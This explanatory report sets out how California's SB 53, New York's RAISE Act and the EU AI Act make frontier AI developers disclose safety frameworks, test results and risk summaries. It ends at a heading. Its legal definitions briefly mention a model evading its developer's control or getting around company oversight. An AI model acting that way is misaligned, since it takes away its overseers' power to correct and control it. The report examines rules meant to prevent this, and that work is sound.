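# Mandatory transparency laws and secrecy at frontier AI companies

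## Frontier AI secrecy and the laws that require disclosure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and until recently these companies decided almost everything that outsiders learned about the models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act now require developers to disclose how they assess and control the most serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some of this information goes to the public and some only to governments. Developers may withhold some of it, chiefly to protect trade secrets and security.

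### What developers keep secret, and from whom

Most developers guard a model's weights more closely than anything else. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent and can try to strip out its safeguards, so a company that keeps its weights closed is guarding them from competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services at once. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Meta did so with Llama 3.3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1.)

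Companies keep their training methods secret mainly from competitors. The same is true of the amount of computing power behind a model, which would reveal something about cost and strategy. Secrecy about training data is more awkward because it also keeps information from authors and publishers who may hold rights in the data. Companies also use new models internally before announcing them, when the public may not know the models exist. A developer has a good reason to withhold the details of a test of whether its model can help make a pathogen, but a developer whose test results are merely embarrassing can give the same reason, and an outsider can't easily tell the two cases apart.

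*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 34% for training data, 31% for measures that reduce risks, and 15% for what happens once people are using the model. Outsiders also could not tell whether leading developers followed several basic practices for protecting model weights, such as watching for insider threats. The index relied on reports that the developers submitted, and its scores describe 2024, before any of the three laws imposed its duties. The scores measure how much companies left out, but not how much the omissions mattered for safety.

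A *trade secret* is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. No office grants or registers trade secrets. A company acquires one by limiting who sees the information and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. The law then protects the company against theft and breach of confidence, but a rival who works out the same training method independently may use it freely. Protection ends once the information is public. A judge examines a trade secret claim only if someone brings a dispute, so a company's own view of what counts as its trade secrets usually goes untested.

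*Classification* is a government's legal power to restrict information on national-security grounds. Once an authorised official decides that disclosure would do damage, only people with a clearance and a need to know may see the information, and people who disclose it can be imprisoned. The main difference from trade secrecy is that the government, not the company, decides what is secret. A company can publish its own trade secrets whenever it likes, but it can't release classified information it holds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) blurs this distinction a little by letting a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or the national security of the United States. The act defines neither term, and the developer makes the first judgement on both.

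### Why lawmakers stopped relying on voluntary publication

Developers were publishing safety information before any law required it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many companies had released safety frameworks, which are written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53 and called such publication an industry best practice. But it also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardised and objective.

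Reporting is inconsistent, under that finding, because each company chooses its own categories, which makes their documents hard to compare. It is insufficient because it leaves information out. The act cites no figures for either problem, and the index scores above are about the closest thing to evidence. New York's legislature later adopted the finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), so its agreement adds little independent support. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also argued in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that the bill would create a level playing field by turning voluntary commitments into law. Presumably, his concern was that candid companies give critics and rivals something to use against them, which puts them at a disadvantage to companies that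 stay silent.

The California Report, published on 17 June 2025, gives the fuller reasoning. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it from a group of academics. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that developers know the most about their own models, so policy should draw on that expertise and leave them room to design their own safety practices. But developers also profit from the models, so someone without a stake should be able to check their claims.

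Their main historical example is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the cigarette companies' own research confirmed it. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research organisations whose calls for more studies made the science still seem disputed. The first regulation, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking may be hazardous, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. The internal evidence came out only through litigation, which ended in 1998 with a settlement between the four largest companies and 52 state and territory attorneys general. Payments over the first 25 years were estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion.

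Bommasani and colleagues say that they don't attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. The tobacco example is a better argument for verification than for publication. Independent scientists had already published the link between smoking and cancer, and the companies still cast doubt on it, which is why Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient. AI is harder to study independently in one respect, because epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, whereas nobody outside a developer can test a model that the developer hasn't released or shared.

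The report's second example, the oil industry, is closer to that situation. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Their private research, like much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, predicted harm that had mostly not happened yet.

Publication also has drawbacks. It may reveal vulnerabilities, help competitors, slow down development or, in the United States, conflict with constitutional limits on compelled speech. In reply, Bommasani and colleagues say they strongly believe, though they don't measure it, that the AI industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which gaining more of one good means giving up some of another. Competitors already know much of what the public doesn't, and companies already produce most of the relevant documents for internal use. General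 descriptions of a risk give an attacker little help. Companies can share commercially sensitive material with a government in confidence, if the government can keep it secure. Even if Bommasani and colleagues are right, further disclosure will involve trade-offs once the industry reaches that frontier. Some scholars also worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of changing their conduct.

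### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. The bill, also Wiener's, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe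 before acting, and he convened the group that wrote the California Report.

Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill on 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report came out. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law still selects models by the computing power used to train them, the feature that Newsom had criticised, but developers of models above that threshold now mainly have to disclose information and follow their own published frameworks.

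New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes how that version would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, remove the ban on release and follow California's text closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds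 the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding bills failing and those that mirror existing industry practice becoming law.

The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show that they meet those duties. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties, including with fines, only on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply.

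Disclosure may turn out to be a first step towards independent checks on AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable and treats the law as a source of evidence for later policy, but it also calls for California to build up its capacity for independent assessment. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors in September 2026, and that in November a panel he had convened recommended mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency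 shutdowns, neither of which is law.

### Which companies the laws cover

The two state laws use the same thresholds. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company that has trained one, or has begun to, is a *frontier developer*. It is a *large frontier developer*, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a rich parent company can therefore qualify.

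Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. According to MultiState, the original RAISE bill was aimed at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and these five remain the obvious candidates. Brookings also says that no current model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations. This is doubtful, because Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 exceeds it. Such estimates can differ because developers seldom publish the figure, and neither state law lists it among the required disclosures. Outsiders therefore often can't confirm from public documents that a model is covered. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover.

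The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which subjects its provider to the Act's strictest duties. A provider may try to rebut the presumption. The rule has no revenue test, so it covers the large American developers and probably some smaller ones too, such as France's Mistral.

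## What California and New York require developers to publish

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each require developers to publish two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how the whole company deals with catastrophic risk from its frontier models. A transparency report covers one model and is due on or before the day that model is released. California's requirements are in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code. New York's are in section 1421 of its General Business Law, and the final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

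Both laws define *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

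The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many small incidents. Suppose a model helps fraudsters take $2,000 from each of a million people in separate conversations. The losses total $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold, so the developer probably has nothing to publish about that risk. The definition also excludes bias, privacy and copyright, as well as harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

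### The ten subjects of a safety framework

Only large frontier developers need a framework. They must write it, implement it, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. The California Legislature lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, and New York has the same ten:

1. How the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
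2. The thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them.
3. The mitigations it applies in light of those assessments.
4. How it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
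6. How it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. The cybersecurity practices that stop insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring the weights of unreleased models.
8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the events that developers must report to the state, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
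9. The internal governance that makes sure its staff carry all this out.
10. How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A framework's effect depends mostly on its thresholds. To write a threshold for biological weapons, a developer has to choose a capability that worries it, such as guiding a novice through growing a pathogen. It then decides which test results would show that a model has the capability, which safeguards would then apply, and who inside the company would have to approve a release. The developer makes all of these choices. Neither law sets a threshold, names a test, or forbids the release of a model that crosses a threshold. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, and its framework would still cover the subject.

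Similarly, a framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties, but this doesn't require the developer to use them. A company that relies entirely on its own staff could presumably say so. The list does make it harder for companies to stay silent. A company that would rather not discuss how it secures unreleased weights, for example, now has to write something about it, and readers can compare that with what its rivals wrote.

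Internal use is the most unusual of the ten subjects because it covers models that a company hasn't announced. But the public sees only the developer's general policy on those models in its framework. The developer sends summaries of its actual assessments to the state in confidence.

### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the review leads to no changes, the developer has nothing new to publish. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

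No official has to approve the change or the reasons for it, and neither law defines "material". A developer can therefore lawfully weaken a safeguard if it does so publicly. This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary system, in which a company could replace a published document without announcing or explaining the change. Now it has to explain the change or risk a penalty. But neither law requires developers to keep superseded versions online, so people who want to check what changed may need to save their own copies.

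The 30-day deadline also means that a developer could release a model before publishing a change to its framework and the justification for that change. If it relaxes a threshold on 1 March and releases a model on 11 March, it has until 31 March to publish both, 20 days after customers started using the model. A reader might spot the change earlier, because the transparency report is due by 11 March and must summarise assessments that the developer made under the framework.

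### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it with an outside party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, and neither does internal use. A company could thus use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Selling access to a few business customers does appear to count, so the company would have to post the report on its public website even though the public couldn't use the model.

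The report must contain seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text, images or audio), its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. Most of this would be on an ordinary product page. Readers can't learn from it how dangerous the model is, except perhaps indirectly from the restrictions.

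Large developers must add four summaries about risk:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

Both laws use the word "summaries" without setting a minimum length or level of detail. A developer that ran forty biology tests might describe them in a paragraph and write that the model stayed below its threshold. It doesn't have to publish the questions, the scores or the evaluators' names. But it must report on the results, so it can't just say that it tested the model thoroughly. It also can't leave out assessments because it dislikes the results, at least if it carried them out under its framework.

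A developer can include this information in a larger document, such as a system card, which is a developer's public account of one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Companies that already publish system cards therefore don't have to produce a second document with the same contents. However, the legally required material may be a small part of a long document, mixed with material that the developer chose to add. California's law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures but doesn't require it, and New York's law leaves out this encouragement.

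### How publication binds the developer

Both laws let the state hold a large developer to its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for biological risk before release. Neither law requires such tests, but if the developer releases a model without them, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

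The laws also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents that the laws require, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could presumably violate them too. If the company in the example skipped the outside tests and then told a journalist that it had followed its framework, it would have committed a second violation.

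There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reports, based on careful tests, that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks is protected even if later research proves it wrong. The exception probably doesn't cover an executive who sincerely says the same thing without looking at the company's own tests, which showed the opposite, because that belief was unreasonable. The exception protects honest mistakes about systems that even their developers don't fully understand. It will also make cases harder to win, since the state may have to show what the company knew and whether its conclusions were reasonable at the time.

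The duty to comply with the framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the commitments that would be most useful to readers. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and it is easier for a prosecutor to prove a violation. A company that writes "an outside laboratory will test each model for at least three weeks" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we consider external testing where appropriate". Companies also have a reputational reason to be specific, and a framework that is too vague might not count as a "compliant document", which would itself be a violation. How vague a framework can be depends partly on the law's wording, which differs between the two states.

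### "Approaches" and "handles"

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* emphasises how the amendments bring the two laws closer together, which could make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. That emphasis is fair for the amendments as a whole, but the few words that New York changed may be significant.

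For example, a company could describe its approach to securing unreleased weights by writing that it uses layered access controls in line with industry standards and reviews them regularly. To describe in detail how it handles the problem, it would seem to need to say more, such as which groups of employees can reach the weights, who approves access and how the company watches for unusual copying. The company could redact details that would help a thief, but it would have to write the passage first and then justify each redaction, whereas a general description contains nothing to redact.

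Alternatively, the two standards may differ little. "Approaches" could cover concrete procedures as well as broad attitudes, and a California court might object to a framework made of generalities, given that the legislature wanted reporting to be "standardized, and objective". New York's act isn't in force yet, so no court has had to decide what "in detail" requires. Still, it seems more natural to read New York's act as requiring more detail, since its drafters otherwise copied California's text so closely that they must have noticed the words they changed. If that reading prevails, readers everywhere will probably get the more detailed framework, because a company has little reason to publish a vaguer one for Californians on the same website.

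### Penalties

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states penalise the same violations: not publishing or submitting a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework. The attorney general enforces these penalties in each state, and New York's act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

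These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but neither law imposes a civil penalty for breaking these rules. Other laws may still apply, since both acts leave existing duties in place.

The penalties are modest for the companies that do face them. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Neither law specifies how to count violations when, for example, a company leaves a defective framework online for a year or releases five models under it. If each model or day counted separately, the total could become serious. If they all counted as one violation, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

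### New York's disclosure statement and power to make rules

New York also, in effect, requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services (DFS). Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without a current *disclosure statement* on file. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, finds that the final act shares definitions with California's but departs markedly from it in other ways.

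The statement covers the company and includes nothing about the safety of its models. It gives the developer's names, its principal address and New York offices, and three contacts for government inquiries. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many will have no owners to list. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of running the scheme.

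DFS must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which will help outsiders work out which companies the two laws cover. A company on the list regards itself as a large frontier developer. A company that isn't listed might fall below a threshold, have no model operating in New York or have failed to file. After notice and a hearing, DFS can charge $1,000 for each day that a required statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. That comes to $365,000 over a year, on top of any other penalty. Only large developers have to file, although the clause refers to "any person" who fails to do so, which is broader wording than the other penalties use.

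DFS opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The article names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to use it, though the act itself names no company. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

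The power to make rules could matter more than the registration. A new office within DFS may adopt regulations to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. The act mentions providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office, but doesn't limit the office to these examples. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. The office might, for instance, try to require fuller test results in transparency reports, although a developer could argue that the legislature had already settled on summaries.

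As of December 2026, DFS does not appear to have proposed any such rule. National Law Review describes DFS's guidance on when to submit the confidential summaries about internal use, but mentions no proposal to require further publication. California gave no agency a comparable power. Its Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, and its Office of Emergency Services can recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Requiring developers to publish anything more would take another act of the legislature.

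### A release day under both laws

Suppose a developer had $2 billion in revenue last year and is about to release a model it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Suppose also that New York's act is in force and customers in both states will use the model. The table shows the developer's duties on release day and what they would be if its revenue had been $100 million.

| Duty on release day | Revenue of $2 billion | Revenue of $100 million |
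|---|---|---|
| Safety framework on the ten subjects | Must be online | No duty |
| Seven basic items about the model | Must be online | Must be online |
| Four risk summaries | Must be online | No duty |
| Explanation of any redactions | Must be online, as far as the reason for redacting allows | The same |
| New York disclosure statement | Must be on file with DFS | No duty |
| No false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies, with a civil penalty | Applies, with no civil penalty |

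The richer company should have published its framework well before that day, because the duty to publish one applies once training has begun, even before the model is released. It can publish its transparency report when it releases the model.

The smaller company could comply with the publication duties in half a page. Its model might be just as capable, and just as useful to someone building a weapon, but the public would learn its release date and supported languages, not whether anyone had tested it for catastrophic risk. The lawmakers accepted this to spare smaller companies the cost of a full framework. California's lawmakers wrote in their findings that the state wants to avoid burdening smaller companies *behind* the frontier. That justification is slightly odd here, since a small company with a model of this size may well be at the frontier.

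The revenue test counts the whole corporate group, so the full set of duties would apply to the smaller company if its group's other businesses took in $450 million. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a start-up that took in $100 million last year and is on course for $2 billion this year keeps the lighter duties until January. Revenue in this industry can multiply within a year, so an important release could come during that delay.

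### What neither law requires developers to publish

Even the $2 billion company can keep most of its technical information private. Neither law requires it to publish the model's architecture (the design of the network), its training data, its weights, or the amount of computing power used. The company must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights.

A separate California law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, according to the legislative counsel's summary at the head of SB 53. This requirement doesn't depend on the 10^26 threshold or on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't repeat or expand it.

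These omissions largely follow from the laws' purpose, which is to show how companies manage severe risks. A reader can learn whether a company tested its model for help with biological weapons without knowing the model's architecture. The omissions also let developers protect much of their most valuable information without invoking the right to redact, since the laws don't require them to include it in the documents.

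Omitting test results is harder to defend on those grounds. Full results would include the questions, the scores, the number of attempts and how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Without them, a reader who learns that a model "did not cross our threshold" can't tell whether it fell far short or missed by a single question, or whether a more determined tester would have got a different result. Some of that detail, such as the questions about making a pathogen, would be dangerous to publish, but the laws also let a developer leave out a harmless overall score.

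## What the European Union requires, and who may read it

The European Commission's AI Office collects the full test results that California and New York let developers leave out, but the public gets a much shorter account and sometimes none. The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market the model's *provider*. Articles 53 and 55 set out the provider's main disclosure duties.

### Who receives what under Articles 53 and 55

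Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the starting point at 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the two state laws, so the article reaches many companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, each provider must prepare information for different readers:

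- The AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation, which must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found.
- Companies that intend to build the model into their own products must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.
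- The public must get a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model, on a template that the AI Office supplies.

Providers also need a policy for complying with copyright law, though the article doesn't require them to publish it. A provider that releases a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to produce the documents for authorities and companies, but it still has to produce the public summary. It loses this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

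The provider keeps the technical documentation in its files until an official asks for it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice fill in a standard form, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), includes the model's architecture and size, the type and volume of its training data, and the energy and computing power used to develop it. Companies building on the model should get the documentation they need within 14 days. The Code encourages signatories to publish this information but doesn't require it. The AI Office can therefore find out how much computing power a developer used, but outsiders still have to rely on estimates.

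The summary of training content mainly helps authors, publishers and other rights holders find out whether a developer used their work. Even a complete summary would not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Providers of models that reached the EU market from 2 August 2025 had to publish a summary at release, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of those companies may offer only older models and still have time. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI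 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article doesn't require them to publish anything. Unlike SB 53, neither Article 53 nor Article 55 obliges a developer to tell the public how it handles severe risks. The commitment to do so is in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

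### The Code's legal status and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the code helps a company but doesn't prove that it has complied. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 attaches a "presumption of conformity" to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, and lets providers "rely on" a code until such a standard exists, though CSET described signatories as having that presumption. Signing reduces a company's administrative burden and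 gives it a better idea of what the AI Office expects. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. That number overstates the Code's effect on severe risks, because the safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has made the same safety commitments as OpenAI but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had said it would not sign.

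Meta must still obey the Act, and the AI Office can still demand its documents. But Meta hasn't promised to deliver the detailed report that signatories prepare for each model, or to publish a summary of it. It is also unclear what would happen if a signatory never published its summary. The Code ties that commitment to Articles 53 and 55, neither of which mentions publishing a safety summary, so the AI Office would probably have to argue that failing to publish it breached some other duty.

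### Inside the Model Report

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report, or *Model Report*, before it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code define the report's contents.

The report first describes the model's architecture, how the company trained it and on what data, how people use it, and how its versions differ. The company must also supply the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

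Next, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for mistakes in its tests or safeguards. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because a filter blocks requests about growing viruses, one such condition would be a reliable way round the filter. If someone found one, the company would have to revise the report. These conditions give the AI Office something specific to watch for.

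The Code departs furthest from the state laws in Measure 7.3, which covers the evidence. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain what the tests involved, how the company scored them, how hard the company tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where applicable.

The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model did something alarming in one run out of ten, five random runs would have a 59% chance of showing no sign of it (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), compared with about 0.5% for fifty runs. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further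 samples, and by requiring the company to include any run that materially informs its understanding of a risk.

The report also describes the safeguards and their limitations, the company's security measures, and the attackers those measures should withstand. It outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. Under Measure 7.4, the company also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers. If no independent evaluator took part, the company has to justify that.

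Competitors would probably value the material under Measure 7.5 most. It covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper or a new way to improve models' abilities. A developer might treat such a discovery as its most important secret, but under the Code it should tell the AI Office.

#### When the report arrives, and what it may omit

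Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can delay this by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim version. That version must include the justification for release and the material on wider developments, but not the test results, so customers could be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office saw any test results.

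The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and even a report submitted on time doesn't give officials a veto. The company can proceed before the AI Office reads the report, but it has promised not to if it concludes that the risks are unacceptable. SB 53 contains no such rule.

The company must deliver the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to it. For example, an American developer that had tested a model with classified information about nuclear weapons could presumably leave out what United States law forbids it to send abroad. A law has to require the redaction, so the company can't withhold information to protect commercial secrets or just because it believes disclosure would harm national security.

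Signatories must also give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. They must update the Model Report when something materially undermines their justification. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company is about to replace it. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

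### When signatories must publish a summary

What the public can read depends on Measure 10.2, which commits signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, with updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories therefore need to publish a summary only if it is necessary for that purpose, and even then only as much as the purpose requires.

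The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. Presumably the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office can object. A company could read the measure narrowly and argue that publication is seldom necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. The case for a broader reading is that outside researchers often notice problems that a company and its regulator miss, but they can look for flaws in a test only if they know something about it. The Code's preamble supports the broader reading. It recognises the importance of involving academia and civil society in understanding models' effects, and calls on signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Still, a company that wanted to publish little could defend the narrower reading without distorting the text.

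There is a separate exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To use it, the company compares the new model with a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The company needs to know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it:

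- creates no materially different route to harm that the company can reasonably foresee
- scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- has no known differences that could reasonably be expected to make it materially more dangerous.

Suppose a company releases a flagship model in March and a smaller, cheaper version in May. The smaller version could well be exempt, but the flagship probably couldn't be if it clearly outscored every earlier model. The exemption for frameworks is harder to use because all the company's models must qualify. So the exemptions mostly apply to less capable models, and the necessity condition matters more for models at the frontier.

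The exemption has two weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if the AI Office never received a Model Report on it, so there may be no official account of the model used for comparison. The Code also defines "similarly safe" one risk at a time, and Measure 10.2 doesn't specify that a model must qualify for every risk. A model no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking surely shouldn't be exempt. The Code requires a match on each identified risk to exempt a model from the six-monthly updates, and repeating those words in Measure 10.2 would have been clearer.

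When a summary of a Model Report is due, it must describe at a high level the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security mitigations in place. The measure sets no deadline for publishing it. The company may remove material that would undermine the mitigations, such as the rules a filter uses to recognise dangerous requests. It may also remove "sensitive commercial information", which sounds broader than trade secrets and might include an unannounced launch date. The measure doesn't require the company to mark or explain what it removed. Readers expect a summary to leave things out, so they are unlikely to notice a deliberate omission.

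### A biological test in California and in Europe

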